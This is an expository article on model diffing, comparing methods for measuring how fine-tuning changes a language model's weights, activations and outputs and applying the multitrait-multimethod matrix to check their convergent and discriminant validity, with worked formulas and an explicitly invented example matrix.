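# Convergent and discriminant validity of methods for measuring how fine-tuning changed a model

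## What fine-tuning can change and how each change is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text (the base model). Developers train it on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does one job well. The fine-tuned model differs from the base model in its weights, its activations, the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and usually in what it writes. Researchers have methods for measuring each of these differences, but these methods often give conflicting results about how much changed, or where. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of personality and ability. They check for convergent validity, which means that different methods for measuring one trait agree, and discriminant validity, which means that a measure of one trait gives different results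 from a measure of another.

Model diffing is the comparison of two related models to find out what differs between them. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a note from the AI company Anthropic, made the phrase popular. It traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group, in 2018. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2019, contains an early public description of systematically comparing models "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions". According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page, some people now use the term more narrowly, for the study of what fine-tuning does to a model's internals.

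### From text to probabilities

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds something to the vector at each position and carries the rest forward. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the step as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

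$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the set of vectors after layer $\ell$. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each position separately. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer.

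After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits $z$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad z = W_U h_{\text{final}}$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

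The weights are the numbers in all these matrices. They stay fixed while the model runs, and fine-tuning changes them. In supervised fine-tuning, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the next token of an example answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely, repeating this many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts them to make outputs that earned a high score more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (Fuad and Qian, 2026) used LoRA to train a model to estimate the depth of water around a vehicle from a street photograph, updating 52.4 million parameters, or 0.49% of the model's 10.72 billion.

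Each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, so changing the weights in layer 10 also changes the activations of later layers, including those whose own weights didn't change. For this reason alone, weight measures and activation measures can disagree.

### Measuring the weights

The simplest measure needs both sets of weights and no input text at all. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite imagery, defines relative weight change as

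$$\rho = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A $\rho$ of 0.01 means that the update is a hundredth of the size of the original matrix. The number tells how far training moved the weights, and nothing about what the move does.

Other papers give similar names to quantities that are not interchangeable with this one. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) divides the sum of the absolute weight differences by the sum of the absolute weights before and after training. By that measure, reinforcement learning changed two Qwen2.5 models far less than supervised fine-tuning did. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the raw norm of the change in each layer's attention weights. For OLMo2-13B, this norm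 rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last.

*TopoTuner* (2026) averages the ratio $|\Delta w|/|w|$ over individual weights. After full fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems, the average was 12.6% for Qwen3-8B and 26.1% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, although only 14.6% and 27.5% of their weights had moved by more than a millionth. This average depends heavily on weights that started near zero, since a tiny shift can double them, so 26% is not equivalent to a $\rho$ of 0.26.

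### Measuring the activations

Measuring anything in this group requires running the models and recording what happens inside them. To compare two models, the researcher feeds both the same $N$ inputs and stacks each model's vectors from one layer into a table with one row per input. The table is called $R$ for the base model and $R'$ for the fine-tuned one. Each input has many tokens, so the researcher must also decide which vector represents it. Zhao and colleagues average over all tokens for their whole-dataset comparisons, and a different choice could give a different score.

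Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, asks whether the two models arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another. The first step is to compute $K = RR^\top$, an $N \times N$ table whose entry $(i,j)$ is the dot product of the vectors for inputs $i$ and $j$, and likewise $K'$ for the fine-tuned model. The second is to centre both tables, which removes the part due to the average vector. The score is then

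$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K \tilde K')}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K'^2)}}$$

with the tilde marking the centred tables and $\operatorname{tr}$ the sum along the diagonal. This is the linear version. It amounts to the cosine of the angle between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers, and it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same arrangement. In OLMo2-32B, Zhao and colleagues found a CKA above 0.98 between base and fine-tuned model up to layer 56, and then a fall to about 0.94 at the end. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, add a practical warning: the plain formula is a biased estimate, and the correction matters most when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. With vectors thousands of numbers long, that is a common situation.

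Procrustes distance asks how much difference remains after the best possible rotation of one set of vectors onto the other (the rotation $Q$ may include a reflection). Klabunde and colleagues give it as

$$d(R,R') = \min_{Q} \lVert RQ - R' \rVert_F = \sqrt{\lVert R\rVert_F^2 + \lVert R'\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_*}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means a perfect match, and there is no upper limit.

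CKA and Procrustes distance can disagree even for a layer with a single neuron. Suppose three inputs give the activations −1, 0 and 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning swaps the last two, giving −1, 1 and 0. CKA is 0.25 and the Procrustes distance is $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. If fine-tuning had instead doubled the activations to −2, 0 and 2, the Procrustes distance would again be 1.41, but CKA would be 1 because it ignores overall scale.

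Neither score says what the change is about. A probe does, for one piece of information chosen in advance. The researcher collects activations for inputs with known labels, fits a small predictor to them, and scores it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. The linear form is

$$\hat y = g(W_{\text{probe}} h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

where $g$ leaves a numerical estimate as it is and applies the softmax when the target is a category. For numbers the usual score is $R^2$, one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average. A perfect probe gets 1, the constant guess gets 0, and a probe that does worse than the constant guess gets a negative score. To see what fine-tuning did, one fits a probe to each model and compares.

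Barez and colleagues list several ways to misread a probe's result. A flexible probe can score well through its own capacity to fit patterns, so they recommend a control task that trains the same probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be read, since later layers may never use it. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be in a form the probe cannot detect.

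The logit lens needs no labels. It takes the vector from a middle layer and sends it straight through the model's own output head, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The result is a list of tokens that the model would favour if it stopped at that layer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the method to a LessWrong blog post and notes that early layers can give noisy readings. Zhao and colleagues ran a closely related test on OLMo2-32B, predicting the next token directly from each layer. Accuracy stayed below 0.05 for the first 50 layers, then rose above 0.60 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, within the last 14. They take this rise as the point where task adaptation emerges. The low accuracy before it could also mean that the output head does not fit the vectors of earlier layers.

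Activation patching tests whether an activation causally affects a model's output, so the researcher must be able to change activations as well as read them. The researcher runs a model on one input, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position, then runs the model on a second input and replaces the corresponding activation with the saved one. If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the saved activation carries information that the model uses. To study fine-tuning, the researcher can copy an activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model on the same prompt and check whether the base model then gives the fine-tuned model's answer. The result depends on which layer, position and component the researcher picks.

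Zhao and colleagues used a coarser method, swapping whole blocks of layers, including their weights, between base and fine-tuned models. On MMLU, with OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered the score by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. They see a pattern in these results that recurs across their datasets, but single effects this small are weak evidence about which layers matter.

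A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary of features trained jointly on the activations of the base and fine-tuned models. It separates the features the models share from those specific to one model. In the first such comparison, between Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, Lindsey and colleagues found that between four and five thousand of a million features were specific to each model. They could not readily interpret most of these model-specific features.

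### Measuring outputs and behaviour

Output divergence compares the two models' next-token probabilities on the same text. It needs those probabilities and no view of the internals. The most common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P$ for the base model's distribution and $Q$ for the fine-tuned model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

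Say the base model gives two tokens the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Then the KL divergence from base to fine-tuned is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.106 - 0.069 = 0.037 \text{ nats}$$

(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). In the other direction the answer is 0.044, so a paper has to state which way round it computed the figure. KL also becomes infinite if the second model gives zero probability to a token that the first allows. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each model with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

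$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M)$$

For the same pair it comes to about 0.010 nats, on a scale that ends at $\ln 2$, or 0.693.

The effect of a 0.037-nat change depends on how the system chooses tokens. If it always writes the most likely token, it writes the same one here before and after fine-tuning. If it samples, the second token now appears twice as often, which could matter a good deal if that token begins a refusal or dangerous advice. Averaging over positions can hide such a change. A shift of 0.037 at one position in a hundred, with no change elsewhere, gives a mean of 0.00037. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead looks at tokens individually, subtracting the base model's logit for each one from the fine-tuned model's. It then ranks the tokens by these differences across many contexts to find out what the fine-tuning was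 for.

Behavioural tests give the original and fine-tuned models the same questions or tasks, and a grader (an answer key, a person or another model) scores the results. The tester needs access only to the models' text. Change is usually measured as the difference between the two scores, which can miss changes in individual answers. Two models that each get 80% of the questions right can differ on as many as 40% of them if they fail on entirely different questions. Klabunde and colleagues therefore list disagreement, the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers, as a separate measure.

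Results also depend on how a test is worded and what it covers. Fuad and Qian tried seven prompts on the same 4,971 flood images with their base model. The average error was 14 cm with the most detailed prompt and 45 cm with a simple one, and the vaguest prompt produced no usable answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, leaving model diffing to find unexpected side effects of training.

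### One model, several answers

These measures sometimes agree. Across the layers of OLMo2-13B, Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.79 between weight change and the cosine similarity of the two models' activations, so layers whose weights changed more tended to have less similar activations. But *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) reports an experiment in which similar weight changes had different effects on predictions. The experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on mathematics, updating only a subset of the LoRA parameters. Training a random subset changed the weights about as much as training a carefully selected one. However, the random subset left the models' top 25 predicted tokens almost unchanged, while the selected subset clearly shifted them.

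The flood model shows the same kind of split inside a single network. Its behaviour changed a great deal, with the $R^2$ of its depth estimates rising from at most 0.612 in the base model to 0.95 after fine-tuning. Fuad and Qian applied several measures to its 40 layers. They ran the probe and the logit lens at the eight layers where image information enters the language part of the model.

| Layer | Weight change (0 = least of the eight, 1 = most) | CKA, base to fine-tuned | Probe $R^2$ for depth, fine-tuned | Logit lens, fine-tuned |
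|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.685 | −0.317 | code fragments |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.852 | −0.270 | code fragments |
| 13 | 0.22 | 0.457 | −0.324 | code fragments |
| 18 | 0.88 | 0.506 | −0.355 | code fragments |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.679 | +0.513 | code fragments |
| 28 | 0.69 | 0.749 | +0.559 | word fragments |
| 33 | 0.45 | 0.698 | +0.553 | symbols and numbers |
| 38 | 0.33 | 0.775 | +0.551 | "the", "depth", "23" |

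CKA indicates that the model's representations changed most from layer 13 to layer 22, with the lowest value, 0.395, at layer 17. The probe did not detect flood depth at layers 13 and 18, but did at layers 23, 28, 33 and 38, where CKA indicates less change. The weights changed most at layer 23 and relatively little at layer 13. The logit lens produced numbers only at layers 33 and 38. The examples Fuad and Qian list for layer 33 are 59 and 426, which are outside the test images' range of 5 to 40 cm. Their example for layer 38 is 23, which is within that range.

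Fuad and Qian conclude that the middle layers reorganise the visual features and the later layers then compute depth. In a follow-up, they trained new adapters on selected layers only. Training layers 3 and 13 put 65.6% of estimates within 5 cm of the true value, compared with 81.0% for training six other layers. This fits their account, though the six-layer version also had three times as many trainable parameters.

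Nobody probed layers 19 to 22, so depth may become readable within the layers that CKA marks as most altered. The probes were trained on at most 480 images. They also scored below zero at every layer of the base model, even though its answers tracked depth to some extent, so a negative score is weak evidence that a layer holds no depth information. If layer 13 of the fine-tuned model does hold some, the probe failed there. Otherwise, CKA and the probe were both right, and fine-tuning changed two different things at different layers.

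## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and how to apply it to fine-tuning

With a single fine-tuned model, such as the flood-depth model, a researcher can't tell whether CKA and a probe disagree because one is faulty or because they respond to different changes. With many fine-tuned models, the researcher can check which measures rise and fall together. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced a way to do this for tests of people, which arranges the correlations between tests in a table and gives rules for reading it.

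### Campbell and Fiske's table

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit". A questionnaire score for honesty depends partly on how honest the person is and partly on how that person answers questionnaires. Suppose the honesty and courtesy scores from one questionnaire correlate at 0.7. Honest people may tend to be courteous, or some people may always choose the flattering answer. Giving the same questionnaire to more people would not show which explanation is right. The researcher needs at least two traits and two methods, and has to measure each trait by each method.

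The multitrait-multimethod matrix holds the correlations between all the resulting scores. Campbell and Fiske illustrate it with made-up data for three traits and three methods. Four entries from their example, for traits A and B and methods 1 and 2, show the four kinds of correlation it contains:

| Kind of entry | Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method (reliability) | A by method 1, repeated | 0.89 |
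| Same trait, different methods (validity) | A by method 1, A by method 2 | 0.57 |
| Different traits, same method | A by method 1, B by method 1 | 0.51 |
| Different traits, different methods | A by method 1, B by method 2 | 0.22 |

The main diagonal of the full table contains the reliabilities. Reliability is agreement between two very similar attempts to measure a trait, and validity is agreement between two very different ones. Campbell and Fiske regard them as regions on a continuum. Refitting a probe with another random seed tests its reliability, and comparing the probe's results with output divergence tests its validity. Comparing a linear probe with a slightly larger probe is a test somewhere between the two.

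They give four criteria for reading the table:

1. Two methods for the same trait should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to justify going on.
2. That correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits that share a method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern, whichever methods the researcher uses.

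Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. The entries above meet the first three, since 0.57 is higher than 0.51 and 0.22. The gap between 0.51 and 0.22 gives a rough idea of the method variance, because both are correlations between traits A and B, but only the 0.51 comes from scores that share a method.

Real data did much worse. In the published matrices Campbell and Fiske could find, method variance usually exceeded trait variance. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst measured on an activity wheel correlated at 0.87, about as high as the wheel's test-retest correlations (0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst). Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box. A researcher with only the wheel might have concluded that hunger and thirst are nearly the same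 drive.

Campbell and Fiske accept agreement between two clearly distinct methods as a minimum for convergence. But no set of comparisons can fully establish discrimination, because a measure of trait A that differs from measures of B and C may still overlap with some trait D that nobody included.

### Fine-tuning runs as the cases

Psychologists compute the correlations in the matrix across people, and the natural equivalent for fine-tuning is to compute them across fine-tuning runs. A researcher would fine-tune many copies of a model with different data, learning rates and training lengths, and compute every measure on every run. The entry for two measures is then their correlation across the runs. Zhao and colleagues instead correlated weight change with activation similarity across the layers of one model, which answers a different question.

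No published study appears to fill a complete matrix for measures of fine-tuning, but parts of the design exist. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) computed four metrics, including CKA, on 21 models before and after fine-tuning on each of five tasks (105 cases). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix with 25 language models as the cases, but its measures are two personality questionnaires and it does not examine the effects of training.

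Similarity scores such as CKA need to be reversed (1 − CKA) so that a higher number always means more change. The fine-tuning runs must also differ enough on every trait. If they all train on refusal examples and barely affect factual knowledge, the scores for factual knowledge will differ mostly because of noise and will correlate poorly with everything. Campbell and Fiske consider restricted variation in only some traits more dangerous than restricted variation in all of them.

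Many measures of change are differences between a score for the fine-tuned model and a score for its base model, and subtraction can lose reliability. If the two scores vary equally across runs and have the same reliability $r$, and they correlate with each other at $c$, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, this is only 0.5. The problem disappears if every run starts from the same base model, because the researcher then subtracts the same number each time.

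Constant errors also don't affect correlations. If a crosscoder counted 500 false features in every run but was otherwise accurate, its counts would still correlate perfectly with the correct counts, so even a perfect matrix can't establish that the size of a reported change is right.

Deciding what the traits are is harder. Suppose a researcher measures change in internal geometry only by CKA and change in outputs only by KL divergence, and finds a correlation of 0.3 across 200 runs. Geometry and outputs may change separately, CKA may be a poor measure of geometry, or the KL figure may depend too heavily on a few prompts. The researcher can't tell which explanation is right, because each trait was measured by a single, different method. A correlation of 0.9 would also be ambiguous, since both measures might have been computed on the same odd prompts. More runs would make either estimate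 more precise but wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

One remedy is to define traits by content, such as refusal, factual knowledge and writing style, and to measure each with every method. For two of these traits, the measures could be:

| Method | Change in refusal | Change in factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Change in how well a probe predicts, before the reply starts, whether the model will refuse | Change in how well a probe separates true from false statements |
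| Output divergence | Mean divergence over the first few words of replies to harmful requests | Mean divergence at the answer to factual questions |
| Crosscoder | Number of features specific to the fine-tuned model that are active on harmful requests | Number of such features active on factual questions |

The measures here rely mainly on the prompts to isolate each trait, and the prompts do this imperfectly. For example, a model that refuses exactly as often as before, but more politely, will show output divergence on harmful requests. Adding style as a third trait would help to detect this. The refusal probe's labels come from the model's own replies, so it is less independent of the output measures than it looks, and Campbell and Fiske ask for methods that are as independent as possible. The researcher can also treat prompt wording as a method. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which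 proposes using the matrix to evaluate language models, does this with direct questions, paraphrases and translations.

The other remedy keeps geometry and outputs as the traits but measures each with at least two methods, such as CKA and Procrustes distance for geometry, and KL divergence and the share of changed answers for outputs. CKA should correlate more strongly with Procrustes distance than with either output measure. This design takes less work and addresses the question many researchers start with. But KL divergence can't measure geometry, so the table has no correlations between different traits measured by the same method and gives no direct estimate of method variance. CKA and Procrustes distance could also correlate because they use the same activations from the same prompts. Computing them on separate sets of prompts removes part of that problem.

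### An invented matrix

The numbers in the next table are invented. They stand for correlations across 40 fine-tuning runs, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Probe: refusal | Probe: facts | Output: refusal | Output: facts | Crosscoder: refusal | Crosscoder: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: refusal | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Probe: facts | 0.30 | (0.78) | | | | |
| Output divergence: refusal | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.90) | | | |
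| Output divergence: facts | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.35 | (0.88) | | |
| Crosscoder: refusal | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.32 | (0.82) | |
| Crosscoder: facts | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.70** | (0.80) |

The correlations between different methods' scores for the same trait are 0.55, 0.52 and 0.58 for refusal, and 0.53, 0.50 and 0.60 for facts, so the methods converge moderately well. They also discriminate in one sense, because scores that share neither trait nor method have correlations of at most 0.32.

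The crosscoder (bottom row) fails because its refusal score correlates more strongly with its own facts score (0.70) than with the other two measures of refusal (0.52 and 0.58). Its facts score has the same problem. An auditor using only the crosscoder might therefore report that a run changed the model's factual knowledge when it had changed only the model's refusals. The probe and output divergence don't have this problem, since their scores for the two traits correlate at 0.30 and 0.35.

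Refusal and factual knowledge correlate at 0.70 when the crosscoder measures both. If they had really changed together in these runs, the probe and output divergence should show it as well. But when one score comes from the crosscoder and the other from a different method, the correlation is 0.26 to 0.32. This gap is a sign of method variance in the crosscoder.

The likely source is that one trained crosscoder supplies both scores for a run. If its training went badly, both counts of new features could go up. Campbell and Fiske report a similar effect in a 1954 study of people in groups. Popularity and expansiveness (how many others a person likes) correlated at 0.84 when the same observers rated both in one task. The correlation was 0.47 when the scores came from group members' judgments in two separate tasks. A researcher could separate the scores in the same way by training two crosscoders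 per run, with different seeds and data, and taking the refusal score from one and the facts score from the other. If the 0.70 fell sharply, errors in individual crosscoders would explain most of it. If it stayed high, the cause would have to be something all crosscoders share.

Forty runs are too few to be confident about any of this. With that many, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.70 extends from 0.50 to 0.83, which covers every same-trait correlation in the table. With 200 runs it narrows to between 0.62 and 0.76. Testing whether the traits relate in the same pattern under every method would also require a third trait, because the two in the table have only one correlation between them.

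### Noise and common causes

Noise in either measure makes a correlation smaller. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, state the limit: two scores can't be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that limit gives an estimate of what the correlation would be without noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

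Suppose a probe and a crosscoder score correlate at 0.45, with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. The limit is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.55$, and the corrected correlation is $0.45/0.55 \approx 0.82$. The two methods may therefore be measuring the same change unreliably, rather than two different changes. The correction also matters for comparisons within the matrix, because a noisy method correlates weakly with everything and can make a more reliable method appear to have a lot of method variance. The crosscoder in the invented example still does poorly after correction, because its 0.70 becomes 0.86 while its correlations with other measures of the same trait rise only to between 0.63 and 0.72.

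The accuracy of the result depends on the reliability estimates used, and these can be obtained in several ways. Xiao and colleagues distinguish a metric's stability (whether it gives the same score when run again on the same text) from its consistency (whether different parts of the test set give similar results). KL divergence computed from the full output distribution is perfectly stable on fixed prompts, but it may change considerably with another set of prompts. A researcher who used the stability figure would therefore correct for too little measurement error. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed tests something different, because it produces a different model, and the two models' scores may differ even when both are accurate.

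Reliability also depends on the runs in the study, because it is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance of the true scores and the errors. If the same instrument has an error variance of 1 in two studies, its reliability is 0.8 for runs whose true scores have a variance of 4, but 0.5 for more similar runs with a variance of 1. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a published comparison in which reliability is mistakenly attributed to the language model judge alone, although it depends partly on the samples the judge scored. So a researcher shouldn't use a probe's reliability from one collection of runs to correct correlations from another. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If both use the same unusual prompts, the corrected correlation will be too high and can exceed 1.

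A common cause has the opposite effect and makes a correlation larger. Longer training may increase every measure of change, whether or not the measures have anything else in common. The partial correlation estimates what remains between $x$ and $y$ after removing the part that a third variable $z$ predicts:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Say two measures correlate at 0.70 with each other, and each correlates at 0.80 with training length. Then

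$$\frac{0.70 - 0.80 \times 0.80}{\sqrt{0.36 \times 0.36}} = \frac{0.06}{0.36} \approx 0.17$$

Almost all the agreement came from differences in run length. However, this estimate is sensitive to the correlations with training length. If they were 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.31, and if they were 0.84, it would be slightly negative. It is safer to include many runs of equal length and look at the correlation among those.

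Whether to remove the common cause depends on the question being asked. If longer training makes a model refuse more, two measures of refusal should both rise with training length. But their agreement is weak evidence that they measure refusal in particular, since any measure of change would rise too. Campbell and Fiske discuss a similar ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that one general factor accounted for 61% of the test's systematic variance. That factor might have been practical experience in industry, which the test was supposed to measure, or skill at multiple-choice tests. Campbell and Fiske conclude that distinguishing between these explanations would require more varied traits and methods.

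### Later statistical methods

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye, and later psychologists built statistical models to compare them more formally. The most obvious model gives each trait and each method its own hidden factor and lets the factors correlate. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo et al., 2026) reports that this model often fails to reach a solution or gives impossible estimates, such as negative variances, even on simulated data designed to suit it. Simpler models are more stable but restrict how method effects can behave, and experts don't agree on which to use.

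Marsh and colleagues return to the original criteria but change how researchers apply them. For every combination of trait and method, they use several indicators, preferably three or more, to estimate one hidden score. The correlations between hidden scores already allow for measurement error, so they need no separate correction. They then test each criterion as a difference between correlations, with a standard error.

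Their example uses data on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries, with five traits (four kinds of motivation, plus achievement) in each of five school subjects. Students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics, at 0.35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics, and at 0.20 with their extrinsic motivation in physics. The same-trait correlation exceeded the other two by 0.16 and 0.31, both many times their standard errors. Averaged over the whole table, correlations for the same trait in different subjects exceeded those for different traits in the same subject by only 0.04.

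In this example, school subjects take the place of methods, and the difference between mathematics and physics is more than measurement error. Marsh and colleagues therefore treat the two dimensions of the table symmetrically. For someone who wants to know whether motivation is specific to a subject, 0.35 is the convergence and 0.51 is the rival correlation, so the difference becomes −0.16. Campbell and Fiske had already pointed out that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. The same can happen in fine-tuning when two probe scores, one for refusal and one for facts, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with its matching output score. Someone trying to measure refusal will call this method variance, but someone who suspects that training changed the model's internal information without changing its answers may regard it as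 the main finding.

Marsh and colleagues suggest more than 200 cases as a conservative minimum for this approach, and would prefer at least three traits and three methods. For fine-tuning, that means more than 200 runs, and perhaps three probes for each trait, each on a separate set of prompts. Short LoRA runs on a small model might make this feasible. Training several crosscoders for every run would take by far the most compute.

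### What happened with language models

Xiao and colleagues applied the original matrix to measures of text quality. Three experts had rated summaries from 17 summarisation models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Xiao and colleagues treated each quality as a trait and each expert as a method, and filled the matrix with rank correlations across the 17 models. Different experts' ratings of the same quality correlated at 0.40 to 0.81. But the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the agreement between experts on coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts' coherence and relevance ratings reflected one underlying characteristic.

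Fluency is a worse case in their table. The first expert's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 with the second expert's fluency ratings but at 0.74 with the second expert's relevance ratings. The 0.74 is between different traits rated by different experts, so a halo effect in one expert's ratings can't explain it. With only 17 models, it could partly be chance.

G-Eval, a metric in which a language model grades a text, separated the qualities less well. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence scores, but at 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance scores. G-Eval's scores for different qualities also often correlated with each other above 0.70. The invented crosscoder had the same fault, which could easily occur in a study of fine-tuning, where one language model may grade refusals, facts and style together. Human graders have this problem too. *LLM Judges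 as Raters* (2026) measured halo, the tendency of an overall impression to affect ratings of separate traits, on two sets of student essays. The median for language-model judges was 0.19 on one set and 0.37 on the other, and both human raters showed more halo than the median on both sets.

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which contains the closest thing to a large matrix for AI safety. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models scored too close to mid-ranked models, and four more on which rankings seemed to depend on whether a model followed the required answer format. They then correlated the model rankings for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

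Benchmarks for the same capability mostly agreed, but they often agreed just as well with benchmarks for other capabilities, so tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge did not measure distinguishable things. For several safety concepts, including refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, pairs of benchmarks for the same concept often had correlations near or below zero. If two tests of refusal rank models differently, a study of the effect of fine-tuning could well reach a different conclusion depending on which test it uses.

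Desai and colleagues say the benchmarks do separate refusal from over-refusal (wrongly turning down harmless requests). Models that scored well on one tended to score badly on the other. It's debatable whether this shows discriminant validity, which depends on the size of a correlation and not its sign. Both kinds of benchmark may be measuring one general tendency to refuse, with the scoring reversed.

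They then tested directly for method variance, using the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, free responses that had to match a reference answer exactly, and free responses graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058. Format was the stronger predictor both times, but the size of the concept effect depends heavily on how the formats are classified.

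The bias benchmarks gave a similar result. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. One widely used measure, accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ's questions describe people in everyday situations without giving enough information for an answer, and the right response is to say so. A model may fail to do this because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

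These numbers need cautious interpretation, mostly for reasons that Desai and colleagues give. The benchmarks don't form a full matrix, because nobody designed them to measure every concept in every format. Their makers often describe the concepts so loosely that two refusal benchmarks could disagree and both be valid. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which probably raises scores on many benchmarks and is therefore a common cause, like training length. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work remove the largest shared component of the correlations. The study also compares finished models from many developers, so it doesn't measure how fine-tuning changed any one of them.

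### When measures of one trait need not agree

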